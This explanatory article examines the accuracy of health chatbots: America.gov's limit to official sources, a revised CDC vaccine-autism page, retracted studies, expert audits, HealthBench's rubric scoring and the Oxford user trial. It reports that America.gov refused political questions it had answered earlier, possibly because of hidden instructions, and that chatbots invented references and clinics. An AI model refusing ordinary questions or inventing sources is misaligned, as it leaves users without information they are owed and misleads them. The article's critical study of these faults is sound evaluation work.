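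Search engines already withhold some answers. In 2022, Google introduced a system to detect questions with false premises, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and said that snippets now appeared 40% less often for such questions. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed AI Overviews from some searches about liver tests in January 2026. The summaries had given normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a person with an abnormal result might have thought it was fine.

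Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases that an investigation had flagged, which is a slow way to find errors. But withholding a summary does little harm on a search page, because the links to other websites remain, whereas a voice assistant that declines to answer may leave the person without any information.

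## America.gov: a chatbot limited to official sources

A developer can also try to prevent bad answers by limiting which documents a bot may use. The US government did this with the chatbot on America.gov, a website the White House launched on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's assurance that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources". This rule should keep out forum posts and fake papers, but it doesn't stop the bot from repeating errors on official pages.

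### What the government has disclosed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for federal agencies, operates America.gov. A White House team called the National Design Studio built it. The team's head, Joe Gebbia, has said the chatbot runs on two LLMs, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company. The government advertises the site as turning "29,000 websites into one". People can ask how to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans without opening an account, and by early 2027 they are supposed to be able to file forms there too.

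This description fits retrieval-augmented generation. If America.gov works this way, the rule about official sources applies to the retrieved passages and links, but it can't guarantee that every sentence of an answer comes from those sources.

An official web address is even less of a guarantee that a chatbot's answers are accurate. The same design studio built realfood.gov, a site for the January 2026 federal dietary guidelines, and added a Grok chat tool. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that the tool contradicted the guidelines it was meant to explain.

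### Answers that came and went

On its first day, America.gov contradicted several of President Trump's claims by citing the government's own records. Then it began to refuse some of the same questions. The table combines observations from *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) and *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026).

| Time | Question | Response |
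|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Official figures show no sharp fall since January 2025 |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refusal |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answers again |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won the 2020 election? | Refusal for one Axios reporter |
| 30 September | The same | "Biden" for a colleague in Arkansas |
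| 30 September, late afternoon | The same | "Biden" for the first reporter |

The bot refused some political questions but still answered others. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 29 September the bot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election, but declined to answer it the next day. That day, it still corrected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

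Nobody outside the project knows why the answers changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that whether a model treats a borderline question as "too political" may be a matter of chance. The two LLMs may also behave differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Reuse can explain why two people got different responses at the same moment, but it can only delay a change in the answers, not cause one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised the possibility that hidden instructions steer the answers towards what the president or his party wants. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

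A few reporters asking once or twice each can't distinguish chance from a changed setting. That would require putting the same question to the bot dozens of times within a few minutes, and repeating the test over several days. The episode does show that the operator separately controls which documents the bot may use and which questions it will answer, neither of which is measured by an accuracy score for answered questions.

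### Gounder's 37 health questions

On the day America.gov launched, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, tested that idea for CBS News in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked the bot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and reports both correct and incorrect answers. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, so patients can't use it to get a second opinion on those agencies' advice.

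A list of 37 questions that leans towards disputed subjects can reveal faults, but it doesn't give an error rate for everyday use, where many people will ask about Medicare. Deciding what counts as an error is a harder problem, because an answer that repeats a false official statement is marked correct if it's compared with the page it cites, but wrong if it's compared with the medical evidence.

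The two standards are easy to relate. Let $f$ be the chance that an answer is faithful, meaning that it matches its source, and $q$ the chance that the source is right. Let $u$ be the chance that an unfaithful answer happens to be right anyway. Then

$$P(\text{true}) = f\,q + (1-f)\,u$$

With invented values of $f = 0.95$, $q = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, the bot is right 86.5% of the time. Perfect faithfulness would raise this only to 90%, the accuracy of the sources. Programs that check citations, like SourceCheckup, measure $f$ but not $q$. The value of $q$ varies by subject. It is probably close to 1 for how to replace a lost Social Security card, and it can be much lower where officials and researchers disagree.

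A bot limited to official sources can also contradict an official. In August 2026 Trump said that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. When Legum checked the claim on America.gov, the bot replied that the United States did not require 72 shots and that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians. It added that CDC materials had described protection against 14 diseases before the age of two, with fewer injections than diseases because some vaccines are combined. That answer was useful, but it depended on what the CDC's pages contained that week. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Trump had by then ordered changes to childhood vaccination. Older and newer pages on the government's 29,000 websites may therefore disagree.

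### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the CDC told parents on its autism and vaccines page that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced that text with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because, it said, studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) attacked the change within days.

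The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk. According to a note, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped to confirm Kennedy. An extractive bot could therefore have given opposite answers from the same page, depending on whether it quoted the heading or the first lines below it.

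The American Academy of Pediatrics responded that the evidence was clear and there was no link. The Autism Science Foundation, which funds research, said it was appalled. A spokesman for the health department defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science". Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

The new wording is hard to catch because part of it is true in a narrow sense, since no study can rule out an effect of every possible size. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The data therefore fit anything from a rate 15% lower to one 2% higher. An increase of up to 2% is strictly "not ruled out", but a parent who reads those words will imagine a far larger one.

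The revised page focused on vaccines given in infancy, which researchers have studied less than the measles vaccine. That gap is smaller than the page implied. Another Danish study of 1.2 million children, published in 2025, looked at the aluminium salts in many of those vaccines and found no increase in autism with larger amounts. Kennedy's search had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, according to Seitz and Armour. That month, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* that Kennedy was still making false or baseless claims about vaccination and autism.

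Suppose a parent asks a bot whether vaccines cause autism, and the bot retrieves the new page. If it quotes the page exactly, links to it and gives the correct date, it has worked as designed. A citation check and EPIC-QA's indexers would both pass the answer, even though it would leave the parent worse informed than before.

Official statements can also affect what people do. CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnant women visiting ED dropped* reports that pregnant women in emergency departments used less Tylenol after Trump made an unfounded claim linking it to autism. The timing alone doesn't prove that the claim caused the drop, though that is the obvious explanation.

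### A retracted paper on hydroxychloroquine

A bot that reads research papers doesn't depend on one agency, but the papers have similar faults. The best-known case from the pandemic began on 22 May 2020, when *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. Among those given the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, 18.0% had died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the estimated risk of death was still about a third higher. Within days the World Health Organization (WHO) paused its own trial of the drug.

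The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company. Outside researchers noticed, among other things, that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give the full data to independent reviewers, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it was published.

An extractive reader working from a collection saved in those 13 days could easily have chosen the paper, because it appeared in a prestigious journal, reported enormous numbers, and answered the question directly in its abstract. The retraction was published later as a separate notice, so copies that people had already downloaded stayed the same. Large collections such as CORD-19 came out as dated releases, so a bot's developer had to install a newer one and check which papers had since been withdrawn.

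A retracted paper's conclusions aren't always false. RECOVERY, a large British trial that assigned patients to treatments at random, found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help. Within 28 days, 27.0% of patients on the drug had died, against 25.0% of those on usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. A bot quoting the retracted *Lancet* paper would therefore have given sensible advice not to take the drug, but would have badly exaggerated its danger.

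A French study of 36 patients, published in March 2020, reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus, and it did much to start the enthusiasm for the drug. The journal did not retract the study until December 2024, so for nearly five years a bot that excluded every retracted paper could still have quoted it.

Preprints are another source of errors. In November 2020, an Egyptian team posted a preprint that reported a very large fall in deaths with ivermectin, a drug against parasites. The host site withdrew it in July 2021 after others found serious problems in the data. By then several reviews had included its results, so removing the preprint from a bot's collection would not have removed the claim.

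Findings can also go out of date without any misconduct. In March 2020, the WHO stated as fact on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air, sometimes beyond close range. Until 3 April 2020, the CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people in public. A faithful bot limited to those two organisations would have repeated both positions.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

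LLMs seem poor at noticing retractions without help. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) took 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had other known problems. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high marks. The researchers then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the responses were positive.

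A claim in a retracted paper may still be true, so the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate. The first result is more informative, because whether a paper was retracted is a matter of fact. But results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence about current systems that search the web.

*MIT Technology Review* (2025) tested tools with a search step, using questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, without mentioning the retractions. Ordinary users would see fewer retracted papers, since questions based on a paper are likely to turn it up. Still, Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and Consensus are offered specifically for finding research, and retraction status is among the first things a researcher would want to know.

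In a more recent study, published in January, researchers tested chatbots with fabricated medical claims. Even the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of them as true, and the worst accepted more than half (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Developers have since updated many of those models. The newspaper also reports that "bixonimania", a disease invented by researchers, entered chatbots' answers through fake papers. A list of approved sources would probably have caught it, but a retraction check would not have done so while the papers remained online.

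### S.A.R.A.H., the WHO's chatbot

A chatbot run by an official institution may still give answers that don't follow official sources. In April 2024 the WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., a "digital health promoter" with an animated face that gave advice on diet, smoking, stress and other subjects in eight languages. It ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old.

That same month, Bloomberg reported that S.A.R.A.H. had described lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, as still in clinical trials, although US regulators had approved it in 2023. The model's training data ended in 2021, which would explain the mistake. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that the bot had made up names and addresses of clinics in San Francisco. The WHO called the system a prototype and warned users that its answers might not always be accurate.

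Neither mistake came from a WHO page. Links to current sources would have helped with both, since a user could have seen that no page listed those clinics. Links would hardly help a parent reading the CDC's new text on autism, because the linked page confirms the answer.

### The choice of sources

One reason to limit a chatbot to official sources is accountability. When a government page is wrong, there is an agency to complain to, a record of what it published and a secretary whom Congress can question. No one is accountable in that way for a sentence that an LLM has put together from thousands of websites. Official pages are also the right source for official facts, such as which documents a passport application needs. Tracing an answer to a page also lets outsiders check it, which is how reporters could compare Trump's statements with his own government's statistics.

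The argument against limiting a chatbot to official sources is that the government then controls both the answers and the evidence behind them. A health secretary who orders a change to one CDC page changes the answers of every bot that relies on it. Users can't see that this has happened, and the government's name makes the answer more persuasive. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites recent research in which attributing false claims to authoritative sources made people more willing to share them. KFF's *Rare or Unverified Outcomes Shape Vaccine Safety and Gender Care Debates* (2026) describes how a federal memo on alleged deaths from COVID-19 vaccines lent credibility to claims that went beyond the evidence.

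Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many US paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for advice on vaccines, and that some now write their own. A bot restricted to federal websites can't turn to other sources in this way.

On balance, limiting the chatbot to official sources makes sense for questions about what the government does or requires, but is much harder to defend for questions of medical fact, because an agency reports evidence that others gathered and can report it badly.

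### Dates, retraction checks and a second source

Printing the source's date beside each answer is easy and would expose stale advice, such as a mask rule from March 2020. It would not have revealed the problem with the CDC's page on autism, where the newer text was worse than the older text. A bot that ranks recent pages higher would even have ranked the worse text first.

The developer could do more by keeping a copy of each page, comparing it with the next version, and telling the user when a statement has been reversed: "The CDC changed this advice on 19 November 2025. It previously found no link." Most changes to official pages are ordinary updates, so a program would have to pick out the reversals, and it would sometimes make mistakes. But a parent or a doctor would want to know about a reversal made without major new research.

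Retraction checks are easier to automate. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for most journal articles, offers a large, free database of retractions, and a bot can look up each paper there before citing it. Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in the first test by *MIT Technology Review*, and 5 in a second test after it added better retraction data. The check misses flawed papers that journals haven't yet retracted. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the 1998 paper that began the scare about vaccines and autism. The check also misses articles that repeat a retracted result. In 2021 *Science* examined 200 articles that cited the retracted Surgisphere papers and found that more than half didn't mention the retractions.

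Consulting several independent sources is a stronger safeguard. Suppose each of three sources has a 90% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. They disagree on the remaining 27% of questions, where the bot can show the disagreement instead of picking one answer. When all three agree, the answer is wrong only about once in 730 cases.

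This would have worked for vaccines and autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics contradicted the CDC at once, and in December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that there was no link. The developer still has to decide who counts as a source, because an anti-vaccine group is also independent of the CDC, and giving it equal space would make a settled question look open.

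The calculation also fails when sources make the same errors. Three health agencies that rely on the same early study count as one source, so the chance that all three are wrong is 10% instead of 0.1%. In March 2020 the WHO and the CDC both attributed the spread of COVID-19 mainly to droplets at close range, so a bot that compared the two would have found agreement.

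## Experts grade the answers: the BMJ Open audit and HealthBench

Many people now ask health questions of general-purpose chatbots, which can draw on any source or none. These chatbots write new text, so researchers cannot score their answers against a marked span of text, and many answers cite nothing a reader could check. Researchers therefore ask medical experts to grade the answers. In an audit, experts read each answer and give it an overall rating. With a rubric, experts list in advance what a good answer to a particular question should include or avoid, and a person or a program then checks the answer against each point.

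### The BMJ Open audit

In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, 2026), Tiller and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. In February 2025 they asked each chatbot the same 50 questions, ten each on vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts from each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic.

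In its press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly steer a layperson towards harm, or towards a treatment that might not work, if followed without professional guidance. The raters considered accuracy and completeness, and looked especially for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the paper's criticism of "hedging language" that created this false balance. Cautious wording can therefore count against an answer, for instance if it presents vaccine safety as an open dispute.

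The published percentages correspond to 124 problematic answers out of 250 (49.6%), of which 75 were somewhat problematic and 49 highly problematic. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

Vaccine questions produced the best answers. Tiller and colleagues report the differences between fields as z-scores, which measure how far each field's results lie from those expected if all five were equally hard. Vaccines had an average z-score of −2.57, while nutrition, the worst field, had +4.35. These scores can't be converted into a share of bad vaccine answers, though that share was presumably well below 49.6%. Health agencies have published a lot of text rebutting vaccine myths, which may have helped the models.

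The form of the question also mattered. A closed question usually has one correct answer, such as "Do COVID-19 vaccines change a person's DNA?" An open question typically asks for a list, such as "Which supplements cure long COVID?" (Both examples are invented.) Open questions produced 40 of the 49 answers that the experts rated highly problematic. Assuming half of the questions were open, that is 32% of the answers to open questions, compared with 7% for closed questions.

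Part of this gap could arise because each item in a list is another chance to give bad advice. If each item has a 10% chance of being bad advice, a list of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one bad item. An open question can also assume something false, as the one about supplements does, and a chatbot that responds with a list makes a mistake by supplying one at all.

The researchers also asked for scientific references and scored how complete and accurate they were. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The answers were hard to read, too. The audit used the Flesch Reading Ease score,

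$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \text{words per sentence} - 84.6 \times \text{syllables per word}$$

Every chatbot scored between 30 and 50 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, the range for university students. Plain English scores 60 or more. For example, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43.

### Questions that invite misinformation

The audit found that half of the chatbots' answers were problematic, but this isn't an error rate for everyday health questions. Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to resemble common queries, but also to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are. Suppose one in ten everyday health questions is this difficult, and a chatbot answers half of those badly but only 5% of the rest. Its overall rate of bad answers would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 ×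 0.05 = 9.5%, though nobody knows the real proportions.

Its loaded questions are still worth asking because people who have just read a false claim about vaccines may well repeat it in their question. They also have more to lose from a bad answer than someone asking about cooking.

The models were also old by the time the results appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5 (November 2022), Grok 2 (August 2024) and three models from December 2024.

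If the 250 answers were independent, the margin of error on 49.6% would be about six percentage points either way. But the five chatbots answered the same 50 questions and may have failed on the same ones. If they always failed on the same questions, the audit would be only as precise as one with 50 answers, and the margin would be about 14 points.

The headlines about Grok deserve particular caution. BMJ Group's release gives 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic. The paper's abstract gives a z-score of +2.07 for Grok's highly problematic answers, which fits a much lower number. If the chatbots were equally good, each would have about 9.8 such answers. With the usual formula for this kind of table, 15 answers give

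$$z = \frac{15 - 9.8}{\sqrt{9.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.804}} = 2.07$$

where 0.8 is the share of answers from other chatbots and 0.804 the share that were not highly problematic. Grok therefore probably had 15 highly problematic answers, or 30%, and the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic ones. Five chatbots and three ratings allow 15 comparisons like this, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance. The overall difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant (p = 0.566).

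### HealthBench's points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, judges each answer on separate criteria, so it can show which part was at fault, unlike an overall rating. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages, covering seven themes, including emergencies and global health. The doctors wrote a total of 48,562 criteria, specific to each conversation, on accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions.

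Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

and a model's overall score is the average over the conversations. EPIC-QA's nuggets worked in a similar way, but they had no negative points and didn't have to be true.

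Suppose someone writes, "My mother is 78 and has COVID. She's confused and short of breath. What can I do for her at home?" The criteria and answers in the table are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency help now | +10 | no | yes |
| Describes the signs of low oxygen | +5 | yes | no |
| Explains how to keep her drinking | +4 | yes | no |
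| Asks what medicines she takes | +3 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes | yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −6 | no | no |
| Score | | 15/25 = 60% | 13/25 = 52% |

The long answer scores higher, although it leaves out the one thing that could save her life. If it also recommended the antibiotics, its score would fall to 9/25, or 36%. Negative points can matter a good deal in practice. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two other rubric tests, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the gap between the leading models.

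A short answer such as "Call an ambulance now", which many doctors would give, would earn only 52%. OpenAI has said that its models outperform doctors on HealthBench, but part of that lead may come from longer answers that address more of the criteria.

### GPT-4.1 as the grader

An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, because doctors would take far too long to check tens of thousands of criteria by hand for every new model. Its macro-F1 agreement with physicians was 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* describes as close to the agreement between physicians.

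*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test that uses the same measure, explains how it works. The researchers calculate one F1 for the criteria that an answer meets and another for those it doesn't meet, then take the plain average. Suppose a physician judges 100 criteria and finds 80 met and 20 unmet. The LLM agrees on 70 of the 80 and on 12 of the 20, so it marks 78 as met and 22 as unmet:

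$$F_{\text{met}} = \frac{2 \times 70}{80 + 78} = 0.89, \qquad F_{\text{unmet}} = \frac{2 \times 12}{20 + 22} = 0.57$$

The grader's raw agreement with the physician is 82%, but it credited the answers with 8 of the 20 points that the physician found missing. Its macro-F1 is 0.73, slightly better than GPT-4.1's. Researchers prefer macro-F1 to raw agreement because a grader that marked every point as met would have 80% raw agreement but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

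Newer graders seem to do somewhat better. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another, over 82,500 decisions. A grader can't agree perfectly with physicians who disagree with one another, as the difference between the groups illustrates.

An LLM probably grades answers better when it has written criteria. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared scores from two LLM graders with physicians' scores for whole answers. The correlation was 0.54 for a grader with a rubric and 0.26 for one without. The published p-values imply that the comparison used only about 50 cases, so the true gap could be much smaller. Even with the rubric, the grader's scores account for less than a third of the variation in the physicians' scores. Averaging over thousands of answers partly cancels out grading errors, but the score for any single answer remains quite uncertain.

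*EvidenceAgentBench* also lists known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for long answers and for their own writing. The second bias is a concern for HealthBench, because an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models. Specific yes-or-no criteria should leave less room for this bias than an overall mark, though a grader from another company would be a better safeguard.

### The worst of several answers

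A chatbot can answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. HealthBench measures this with a score called worst-at-$k$. The tester collects $k$ answers to each question and keeps only the lowest score. In its simplest form, with $|Q|$ questions and a score $s_{q,i}$ for answer $i$ to question $q$,

$$\text{worst@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \min(s_{q,1},\dots,s_{q,k})$$

If four answers to one question score 70%, 65%, 60% and 25%, the average is 55% and the worst is 25%. The average is a fair guide for a company comparing two models, but the worst score would matter more to someone with chest pain who happens to get the fourth answer.

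According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were still a third lower. The models were especially unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing facts. Some of the drop may come from the grader, GPT-4.1, because taking the lowest of several scores also selects answers that it marked too harshly.

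### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's more recent models. Because long answers can meet more criteria, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. For an unadjusted score $s$ and an average answer length of $\ell$ characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

where $c$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with an average of 1,760 characters, so it gains 2.99 × 240/500 = 1.4 points and ends up with 58.3. The table shows four of the five models in the card. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional tests tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

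| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length | HealthBench, adjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on HealthBench only after OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the unadjusted scores, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are ahead of it. Some correction is sensible, since padding an answer shouldn't improve its score. But OpenAI sells the models, and it also wrote the test, supplied the grader and chose the size of the correction. It cites the results as evidence of progress, for example in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

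OpenAI publishes both sets of scores, which lets outsiders see the effect. On 22 September 2026, it also replaced GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. An outsider could have found such an error by running the public conversations, but couldn't easily find a bias in what the criteria cover.

The model that scored 58.3 on HealthBench scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians had agreed on, and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, so a score of 58.3 doesn't mean that 58% of the answers were right. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", meaning that the remaining differences between top models come largely from flaws in the measurement. That is plausible, given how often physicians disagree about the criteria. The company now recommends tracking progress with HealthBench Professional, which now separates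 OpenAI's new models best but covers clinicians' work. The public's questions are mostly in the original HealthBench.

### Respiratory questions and newer chatbots

Independent audits of newer chatbots report better results than the *BMJ Open* audit. The one closest in topic to COVID-19 is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026. Three chatbots answered 150 patients' questions about respiratory health, and the raters didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer. The table counts answers from the first round.

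| Rating | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 132 (88.0%) | 122 (81.3%) | 111 (74.0%) |
| Accuracy of 3 or 4 out of 4 | 135 (90.0%) | 125 (83.3%) | 115 (76.7%) |
| Major factual error | 4 (2.7%) | 8 (5.3%) | 11 (7.3%) |
| Major safety error | 5 (3.3%) | 9 (6.0%) | 15 (10.0%) |

Grok had more major safety errors than major factual errors, so at least four of its answers were unsafe without containing a major false statement. An answer can be unsafe in this way if it leaves out a warning sign or suggests a routine appointment to someone who needs an ambulance. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) gives similar examples from an earlier study of four chatbots, in which chatbots omitted emergency precautions about miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

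Between 12% and 26% of the respiratory answers were unacceptable, whereas 49.6% of the answers in the *BMJ Open* audit were problematic. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but how much is unknown because the two audits also used different questions and rules. Small audits are hard to interpret because a chatbot can avoid errors by chance. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which covered a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 11 answers, though the reviewers judged none potentially harmful. It found no such statements in ChatGPT 5.5's 11 answers, but a chatbot that makes one in 20% of its answers would still give 11 answers without any about one time in twelve.

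Reviewers can agree closely when the rules are specific. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers rated 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes by comparing each one with six points from treatment guidelines. Their agreement on safety was 0.874 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect. A checklist like this makes ratings consistent, but it can leave out what a particular patient most needs to hear.

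### Faults that each method can find

| Fault | Method that finds it well | How a test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Experts who read the whole answer | The rubric has no criterion for that error |
| Omission | Positive criteria in a rubric | The questions need only a yes or no |
| Missing urgency | A separate safety rating | Points for minor details make up for it |
| Bad references | Looking up every reference | The raters judge only the text |
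| Variation between runs | Worst-at-$k$ or repeated questions | The testers ask each question once |

References need their own check because newer models still invent them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested the three models on questions about a skin disease. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoided inventing them but left the reader with nothing to look up. Even a real reference may not support the claim, as citation checks on other chatbots showed.

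The January 2026 study of fabricated medical claims tested a narrower skill, whether a chatbot rejects a falsehood it is given. Some of the claims fooled even the best chatbot. Because the researchers made the claims up, nobody needs to argue about the correct answer. However, this method can't detect omissions, and a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score unless the test also included true ones.

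Even a low error rate can produce many errors when people ask many questions. ChatGPT-5.5 made a major safety error in 5 of its 150 respiratory answers. If errors occurred independently at that rate, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 49% chance of receiving at least one answer with a major safety error. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each asked one question and one answer in a thousand contained such an error, about 230,000 people would receive one every week.

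## The Oxford trial: what people do with a chatbot's answer

Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK to measure what people type to a chatbot and what they do after it answers. An expert who only grades the chatbot's answers sees neither. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) concluded that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026, after a 2025 preprint titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

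The 2018 study of voice assistants also recorded people's decisions, but everyone in it used an assistant. The Oxford trial had a control group, so it could compare using a chatbot with what people already do.

### Ten invented patients

Doctors wrote ten scenarios with symptoms, a medical history and details of daily life. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. Looking down is painful, an important clue. According to VentureBeat, the scenario also contains distractions, such as his regular drinking and stressful exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs to go to hospital at once. A team of doctors agreed unanimously on the right conditions and course of action for each scenario.

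The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three LLMs that were current in late 2024: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All participants then named the condition they suspected and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

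| Who or what gave the answer | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, at some point in its conversations with participants | 65.7% |
| Control group | 47.0% |
| Participants who used a chatbot | at most 34.5% |

At these percentages, the control group was about 40% more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition, not 76% more likely, as VentureBeat writes. The 76% probably comes from a ratio of odds. If the chatbot users averaged 33.5%, their odds were 0.335/0.665 = 0.50, while the control group's were 0.47/0.53 = 0.89, or 1.76 times as high.

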